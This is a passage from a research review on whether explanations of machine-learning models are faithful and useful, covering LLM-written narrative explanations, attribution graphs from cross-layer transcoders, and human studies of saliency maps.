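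This would matter less if the judge could read the passage. Hong and Roth describe the judge as seeing it, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, the template gave the judge part of the passage that it would not otherwise have seen.

Other results in the paper fit that reading. For Llama 3, a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points, though the top-ranked sentence did much better. Quoting the top three sentences instead of one increased the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Qwen's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 22.8 points, almost as much as Llama's own reasoning did. Hong and Roth also trained a smaller language model, which was always given the passage, to imitate the base models. Adding the template sentences to its training changed its accuracy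 by at most one point.

The size of the gains also depends on the wording and the judge. The template with both sentence and word contains everything in the sentence template, but its gain for Llama is only about half as large. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge for Llama's answers, the sentence template's quotation still produced a larger gain than the rewrite (3.9 points compared with 0.6). This is a reason to quote evidence rather than paraphrase it when predicting answers about the same passage, even if part of the gain came from information about the passage rather than about the base model.

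### Five experiments with electricity forecasts

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied a kind of narrative that language models in an earlier experiment had rated 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for aspects of quality such as plausibility and coherence. The new base model forecasts a French household's weekly electricity consumption from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for each of 60 test weeks. The same two models then acted as judges, with instructions to answer like someone with a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments, but all concern the same 60 weeks in one house.

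The first four experiments compare judges who had only the SHAP scores with judges who also had the narrative. An odds ratio above 1 means that the narrative helped.

| Task for the judge | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) |
| 2. The same, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.24 (0.68 to 2.28) |
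| 3. Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) |
| 4. Estimate the error after studying five example weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) |

The fourth experiment included narratives only with the examples, to test whether judges had learned something they could use without a narrative. The figures for the second experiment come from a Bayesian analysis.

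None of the four differences is significant. The abstract states that narratives "do not improve task accuracy", but the intervals are too wide to establish that. For a question in the third experiment that judges get right half the time without a narrative, the interval for their accuracy with one runs from 44% to 70%. Lukassen and colleagues had also set a rule that an effect would count as negligible if at least 95% of the estimated probability fell in a narrow band around zero. When they compared judges who had everything with judges who had only the input features in the first experiment, the figure was 34.8%.

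The first and second experiments also give an idea of how much the results vary by chance. According to the paper, judges in both had the same task and saw the same weeks, narratives, scores and accuracy figures. They were right 39.2% of the time in the first experiment and 47.9% in the second, a larger gap than any of the differences in the table.

Estimating the error is an odd test of an explanation, because the error depends on how much electricity the household really used, so even a perfect account of the base model might not help. The judges found it very hard. Since 29 of the 60 errors fell in the "medium" class, a judge who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, more often than any group in the first two experiments. Only the third experiment tested whether judges could predict what the base model would do. Lukassen and colleagues changed the three most influential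 inputs, ran the model again and had the judges predict whether the forecast would be higher, lower or similar. The narrative group did slightly better there, but 60 weeks are too few to tell whether that was luck.

### Placebo text and raised confidence

The abstract also reports that narratives inflate the judges' confidence, rated from 1 to 5. The first experiment doesn't support this. Average confidence was 3.33 with the input features alone and 3.81 once judges also had the SHAP scores and the model's accuracy figures. Adding the narrative raised it to 3.92, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.62).

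The second experiment gives better evidence. Some judges received a placebo, a narrative that the language model had written about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real narrative. The real narrative raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the placebo's effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the placebo and the real narrative was not significant either. Lukassen and colleagues infer that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The averages fit a weaker claim, that the placebo raised confidence roughly two thirds as much as the real narrative. Even the real narrative raised it by only about 0.14 points, and the third and fourth experiments found no significant increase.

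### Forecasts from unfamiliar inputs

The last experiment produced the clearest result. Lukassen and colleagues altered the consumption figures for the preceding weeks, making them abnormally low in the cold season and abnormally high in the warm one. They ran the base model on these inputs, computed new SHAP scores and had the language models write new narratives. When asked whether each forecast was reliable, the judges recognised 30% of those based on altered figures as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them.

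Judges with narratives did slightly better on ordinary weeks, with 98.3% correct instead of 95.0%. Both changes occurred because judges with narratives were less likely to call any forecast unreliable. A standard index from signal detection theory measures how well people tell two cases apart, separately from how readily they raise an alarm. Calculated from these percentages, the index is about 1.1 both with and without narratives. So the judges could distinguish altered weeks from ordinary ones about as well as before, but the change is still harmful in practice because they raised the alarm half as often when they should have.

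The prompt may have contributed to this. It called for an explanation of how far readers could trust the forecast, and included the model's average error on normal test weeks. In one narrative about an ordinary week, GPT-4o wrote "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kWh, but the forecast was off by 33 kWh. A language model that gives similar assurances about altered inputs will mislead its readers, even if it reports every score correctly. Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate warning, computed by comparing the inputs with the training data and shown before the narrative.

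### Readers who can't use the table

The judges in all these experiments were language models, which limits the conclusions more than the small sample does. GPT-4o can read a SHAP table, so it may learn little from a narrative it wrote from the same table, whatever background in statistics the prompt gives it. A loan applicant who has never heard of SHAP could learn much more. Lukassen and colleagues think the problems they found could be worse with people, because people are more easily impressed by fluent writing. Both are possible, and testing them requires experiments with people.

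The studies that did involve people are more favourable. Martens and colleagues tested narratives from their XAIstories system, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* reports that these were substantially easier to understand and preferred by lay users and experts. David Martens co-wrote both papers. Making explanations easier to understand is a real benefit, because people can't use an explanation they don't understand. But neither result shows that readers could predict the base model any better. Lukassen and colleagues cite research by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

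*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The data cover 13,659 cases, including 2,103 deaths. To write the explanations, a language model receives the patient's clinical notes and medical knowledge, such as the thresholds for test results, as well as the SHAP scores. On measures that the researchers call human-aligned, these narratives scored 0.807 and the plain SHAP explanations 0.558.

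The paper also reports better predictions. The area under the curve, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a patient who died above one who survived, rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. The improvement came from adding information from a medical terminology to the predictor's inputs, so it isn't evidence for the narratives.

The clinical notes make such a narrative more useful to a doctor but harder to interpret as an explanation, because the predictor never sees them. If the notes mention that a patient stopped taking a heart drug, the narrative might include this among the reasons for concern. It may be the most important sentence for the doctor, but it can't be a reason for the model's score. Chandrasekaran and colleagues aim to give clinicians a complete picture of the patient, which is a different goal from explaining the predictor, so a reader would need to know which statements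 serve which goal.

Other systems let users choose what to have explained. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* mentions TalkToModel, a dialogue system by Slack and colleagues in which people can ask further questions about an explanation. The loan applicant could ask such a system what would happen with an 18-month loan. If the system runs the random forest on the changed application, the applicant learns a fact about the base model that wasn't in the SHAP table, whereas an answer based on the table would only repeat the guess in the letter.

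## Written labels and causal graphs for a language model's internal features

The most layered explanations in current use concern the inside of a language model rather than its inputs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains a more readable replacement for part of the model, labels the replacement's internal features, and computes a graph of how they affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers then prune the graph, group the remaining nodes by hand, and test the resulting diagram by intervening on the original model. Labelling, the oldest of these steps, began with single neurons.

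### Describing neurons

A neuron in a language model outputs one number for each token, called its activation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave GPT-4 pieces of text with one neuron's activations and had it write a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on a text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored. The researchers did this for every neuron in GPT-2, an older language model.

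OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether each neuron is active on all the texts that refer to the concept in its description, and on no others. It also tested whether the neuron mediates that concept's effect on the model's output. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test and "little to no causal efficacy" on the second. The second failure is less surprising, because GPT-4 was given only data on what activates each neuron, not on what happens when someone changes it.

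Many neurons are also hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many more features, of which only a few are active at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automatic labelling to these features.

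The procedure for writing and testing labels has changed little. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one language model writing a label from texts that activate a feature, and another using the label to predict activations on new text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that the score in the benchmark SAEBench is the share of new texts that the second model correctly classifies as activating the feature or not.

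That share depends on which texts the judge sees. Suppose a feature is active only on text about Texas, but its label is "US states". If the other texts are random, few will mention a state, so the judge will do very well with the wrong label, but it will do badly on texts about Ohio. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder examples, in which a similar feature is active but the labelled one is not. It also has two language models test only each other's labels.

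Describing what activates a feature and predicting what happens when someone intervenes on it are separate problems. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), features with similar top examples that promote similar words can still have different causal effects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, score the two kinds of description separately. Their system, an agent that chooses its own experiments, beat an earlier method by 13.1 percentage points at describing what activates a feature, and beat a different method by 38.9 points at describing the effects of an intervention. The larger gain suggests that effects had received less attention, although gains over two different methods aren't directly comparable.

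### A replacement for the neurons

A language model of the usual kind alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, in which neurons process the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace only the neurons. Their replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

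$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the information that reaches layer $\ell$ in the original model, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features computed from it, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training chooses the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to minimise the difference between real and imitated outputs plus a penalty for active features.

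The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

A stricter test is to run the model with the transcoder in place of the neurons, so that errors in earlier layers carry into later ones. On the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1, replacing all 32 of its MLP layers. The pictures kept their composition and broad outlines, but textures and small objects changed.

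To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct this replacement by adding the missing part of each MLP output back as a fixed error term and holding the attention patterns at their values in the original model. They call the corrected version the local replacement model, and its output on that prompt exactly equals the original's. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work alike.

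### From features to a graph

Fixing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can read it off as a number. The graph's edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the direct connections between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the edge is 2. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Other nodes stand for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms. The error nodes have no inputs of their own, so a path that leads back to one stops there.

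Ameisen and colleagues measure the unexplained part with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from anything other than error nodes, weighted toward nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. If each node on a three-step path gets 10% of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.9 and the replacement score is 0.73 (0.9³).

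The replacement score therefore falls as paths get longer, which favours transcoders that write across layers. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while transcoders trained separately for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, so other researchers can reproduce scores of this kind on public models.

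A graph can score well and still miss the main point, because it takes the attention patterns as given. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model probably attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. They report that this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, and neither score counts it as an error.

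### Labels and groups made by hand

Ameisen and colleagues label each feature in a graph by looking at the texts that activate it, the words it makes the model more likely to output and the features it connects to. They sometimes start from an automatic label but found labels written by people generally more reliable.

Ameisen and colleagues could check human labels for arithmetic features by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" from ordinary text, but in the additions it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Nobody can run every case for a label such as "harmful request", and they expect the errors there to be worse.

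A full graph can have millions of edges, so a program keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The smaller graph comes from the default setting, which Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary.

People then merge related features into groups called supernodes, because the features are often narrower than the idea a reader needs. For example, twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" shared no feature that promotes the word. Grouping is the least controlled step. A supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. No automatic method the researchers tried could produce all the groups they needed, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. They also chose not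 to measure how much of the output the final diagram explains, because the diagram leaves out parts they consider necessary but boring.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the paper's causal graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

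Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features and those that promote "Austin", but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital" itself, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

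For the strongest test, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model then output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, but needed stronger activations when the place was not a US state.

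### What the interventions can confirm

Lindsey and colleagues present their diagrams as hypotheses about the original model, and rely on the interventions to show that a hypothesis captures something real. If the original model responds as predicted, many worries about the lower layers, such as a wrong label or an arbitrary threshold, matter less. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they couldn't redraw a group to fit the results.

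Some of the predictions could hardly fail, though. Researchers have to intervene on a cross-layer feature over a range of layers. They fix the MLP outputs within that range in advance, so the change spreads only through connections they used to compute the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects of one feature on another are therefore "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically. Only the effects on C and on the word test the graph. The weakening of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example may therefore be little evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important check.

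Experimenters still make choices after they fix the labels. They usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the acronym example, inhibiting one group of features had only a minor effect at −1 times the normal value and a visible one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that larger negative values are needed because the features capture only part of each mechanism and the intervention has to outweigh the rest. But such values may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the label.

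With enough settings to choose from, it is easy to find one that makes "Austin" less likely, because almost any damage to the model could do that, but it is much harder to get "Sacramento" by accident. Getting "Sacramento" by swapping the "Texas" features for "California" features is therefore good evidence that these features carry information about the state, and that the model uses it to choose the answer. It is weaker evidence for how the model combines the state with "capital", since "California" features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. Making the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city would separate the two explanations, because the model should answer "Los Angeles" if the diagram is right.

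The addition experiments include a prediction that failed. For 36 + 59, inhibiting the features for a final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against drawing strong conclusions from the first.

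*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a control for generic damage. It groups features automatically and compares each intervention on a labelled group with one on randomly chosen features. The random set has the same number of features in each layer but comes from outside all the labelled groups. If both interventions change the answer equally often, the labels are no help in predicting which interventions will change it.

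Other follow-up work has kept to the original pattern or relaxed it. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts group the features, and replacing the Mars features with Earth features changes the output to match. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces only prompts that the model answered correctly, and describes its interventions as changes to the replacement model. The graph also comes from the replacement model, so agreement between the graph and the interventions is only weak evidence about the original model.

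Selecting which results to publish is a separate problem from easy confirmation. Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes, which they describe as existence proofs. Failures on other prompts don't weaken the Dallas result, but it can't show how the model usually recalls facts.

### Beyond selected examples

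Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer research model. For 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured how much the activation of later features changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence assigned by the graph. This is the best evidence that the graphs are right about more than a few selected paths. However, the comparison doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones, and it includes direct effects, which are almost guaranteed to match.

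Another test made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each later layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the original model's activations better, did slightly worse on this test. A path of many steps therefore deserves less trust than a short one, even if every step looks plausible.

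*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no independent faithfulness audits of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders.

### Steps that the replacement skips

A cross-layer transcoder can match a model's activations and still get the model's steps wrong. For example, a model might work out "Texas" from "Dallas" in one layer and "Austin" from "Texas" in a later one. The transcoder can represent this with one feature for each step. But training penalises active features, and a single "Dallas" feature that writes to both layers gives the same outputs with fewer of them.

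Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a toy model that computes logical functions, so its true steps are known. The transcoder turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. They also found preliminary signs of this in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. They did the work in a one-week research sprint, so the toy result is firmer than the rest.

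Researchers at Anthropic published an even simpler example on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but a transcoder trained on data with repeated examples can learn a different mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case in their own graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. If that reinforcement happens in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

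An error of this kind removes steps, so it would not explain why "Texas" appears between "Dallas" and "Austin". It could explain the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which might be a memorised link in the original model or a longer route that the transcoder has shortened.

### Back to neurons

If the replacement introduces error, one option is to use the model's own neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found that transcoders did better on every measure. Later work has made neurons look more useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to trace circuits through a model's neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

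In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output connections. In the late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half of all feature activity.

To find out whether the other features reflect anything in the original, they compared how a transcoder and the MLP layer it imitates respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same response. The copies alone reached about the same figure, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05. So a transcoder that reproduces the layer's outputs well may still respond quite differently when the input changes, and a causal explanation depends on those responses.

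They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of the million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 reappeared in the other, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. A graph built from features that did not reappear might contain different ones after the transcoder is retrained. Caraker and colleagues found a similar instability in feature rankings across retrained models, but those models could themselves differ. Retraining a transcoder leaves the base model unchanged, so any differences come from the explanation.

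Neurons don't replace the features entirely. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to a particular two-word phrase. The transcoder feature they selected was active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron they selected was almost never active on it. In a prompt about the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, while the transcoder had a feature just for red. The researchers are unsure whether the original model really represents such concepts separately. They mainly studied per-layer transcoders, and their evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful is preliminary. They also measured only responses to small changes, not to interventions like the California swap.

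The neuron-based method provides a check on the Dallas example without using a transcoder, so its evidence doesn't share the transcoder's errors. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question about cities, states and capitals, and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer, which supports the general claim that language models can recall a capital in two steps. These results can't show how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Austin" came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut.

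## What people learn from explanations, and what counts as understanding

An explanation of a network can be correct without helping readers predict what the network will do. Researchers have to test people to find out whether it helps.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image classifier would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and the classifier's answers for those images. Half of the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps for the training images. Independently of that, half saw bar charts of the classifier's ten highest class scores. The 14 test photographs had no maps,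 so a map couldn't reveal the answer.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The bar charts made no significant difference, alone or with the maps.

Neither group predicted the classifier's answers well. The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs (six times correctly and four times by mistake), so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants expected the classifier to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. The maps also drew people's attention to features that a map can mark, such as ears or legs. These made up 84% of the features participants thought the classifier relied on, against 55% without maps. That helps if the classifier does rely on ears and legs, but it may distract people from lighting or contrast, which no map can mark.

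Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw five images with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new images without any map. They did this three times. With the first five images, some participants saw no maps, some saw real maps, and others saw a map that marks whatever catches the eye in a picture, regardless of the classifier. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests, in per cent.

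| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The leaf classifier used details that untrained people would hardly notice. The plain gradient was among the best methods for leaves, although it was one of the weakest for huskies. No method helped with the foxes, which the classifier often confused.

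Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. In their data, maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes were more alike. There were only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could explain this, but the result is a good reason to try methods such as concept relevance propagation, which split a map by what the network detects.

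They also compared usefulness with scores on a deletion test and found a weak relationship that may even have been negative. A good deletion score therefore can't replace an experiment with people. The result doesn't establish that faithful maps are less useful, because deletion tests have faults of their own.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

In the husky task, people learned about a shortcut from saliency maps without being given a hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some classifiers to rely on an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test a classifier, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes, and counted it as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of them to the class associated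 with the cue.

In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut and others didn't. They saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the answer, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user supplies. A control group saw only the classifier's answers. These are the median ratings:

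| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that with a warning only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model. That is right if rejecting a model means rating it below the midpoint. But the median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Without a warning or an explanation, people gave the sound and faulty models the same median rating. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the faulty model's median rating dropped a point and the sound model's didn't. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, which is useful, although a hesitant reviewer may still approve a faulty model.

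The maps themselves gave people little help in telling the faulty model from the sound one, which ignored the tag. For images with the tag, the researchers used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. In the dog-breed task, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. SSIM's weaknesses had already complicated the randomisation tests, but the other three methods also gave similar scores for the two models. A reader who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have wrongly concluded that the sound model used it.

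The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Colin and colleagues showed people equal numbers of right and wrong answers and had them work out the classifier's rule, so participants had reason to look for something odd. Approving a model that mostly seems to work is closer to what a hospital does, and gives people less reason to be suspicious. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts, because their explanations differ between models with and without the shortcut. The explanations would then contain information about the shortcut, but someone with a single model has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with and would have to notice the problem from one set of explanations.

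### Highlighted words

People also accept explanations that have nothing to do with the model. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, sent 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. In five reviews they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores, and in the other five they highlighted random words from outside the top five. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification.

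On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations and 2.59 of the five random ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but still accepted a random explanation about half the time. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a classification and some marked words invent a connection between them. Some participants may instead have simply agreed that the review was negative, since the classifier was usually right. Either way, accepting the real highlights is weak evidence that people had learned anything about the model.

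Readers may misread even a correct highlight. Schuff (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, found that features of the text and the display distort how important a highlighted word seems to laypeople. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) adds that the words next to it also affect how important it seems. Schuff reduced some of these distortions by adjusting the scores or by replacing the coloured words with bar charts. This is evidence for layers that only translate a map, since a bar chart can help people take in the information already in the map even though it adds none about the model.

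Other misreadings are harder to fix with a better display. According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people infer more from saliency maps than the maps support, and they generalize from an explanation of one decision to the whole model. For example, an applicant who learns that a short work history counted against her may conclude that it counts against everyone.

### One explanation or several

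Few experiments compare one explanation with several combined. In medicine, for example, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 68 studies that used a single format and 14 that combined text with visuals. Comparing formats across studies doesn't help much either, because user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance (*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, 2025).

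Hase and Bansal tested LIME both alone and in a composite with three other explanations. On the income data, LIME alone raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11.3 percentage points (p = 0.014), while the composite raised it by only 0.3 points. Different people saw the two versions, and the difference of 10.9 points has a margin of error of about 14, so it could be chance. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the three additions helped, and the additions may have obscured the useful part.

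*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) studied recommendations for groups and compared giving people no explanation, a text explanation, and a text explanation with a graph. It found no significant difference in how well people understood the system (p = 0.23) or thought they did (p = 0.10). The study could have missed a small benefit. But the system only combined the members' preferences by a fixed rule, such as adding up their ratings, so it was easier to explain than a neural network.

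Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, found a clear effect on a different kind of measure, people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. They showed 128 people seven charts from published studies, including SHAP and LIME plots and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without and once with an explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image and some background information. With the explanation, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with less experience of such tools gained most.

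This is the right comparison for testing an added layer, because both conditions include the chart. But the experiment measured only whether people felt they understood the model better, not whether they did. The added text also promoted heatmaps. For the circuit board, people read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, because the researchers had instructed the language model to mention such improvements. This chart had the largest gain in reported understanding. Promoting heatmaps could raise trust without teaching anyone how the model works. The experiment had no placebo text to separate the two effects, although the studies with language models as judges suggest one is needed.

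Participants spent only about 5% longer on a page with an explanation, a difference that wasn't significant, even though the explanation of the circuit board is nearly 200 words long. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or many of them may have only skimmed it.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes choosing combinations by what each explanation adds. If $X$ is the explanation a person already has and $Y$ is a new one, the gain is

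$$\mathrm{gain}(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

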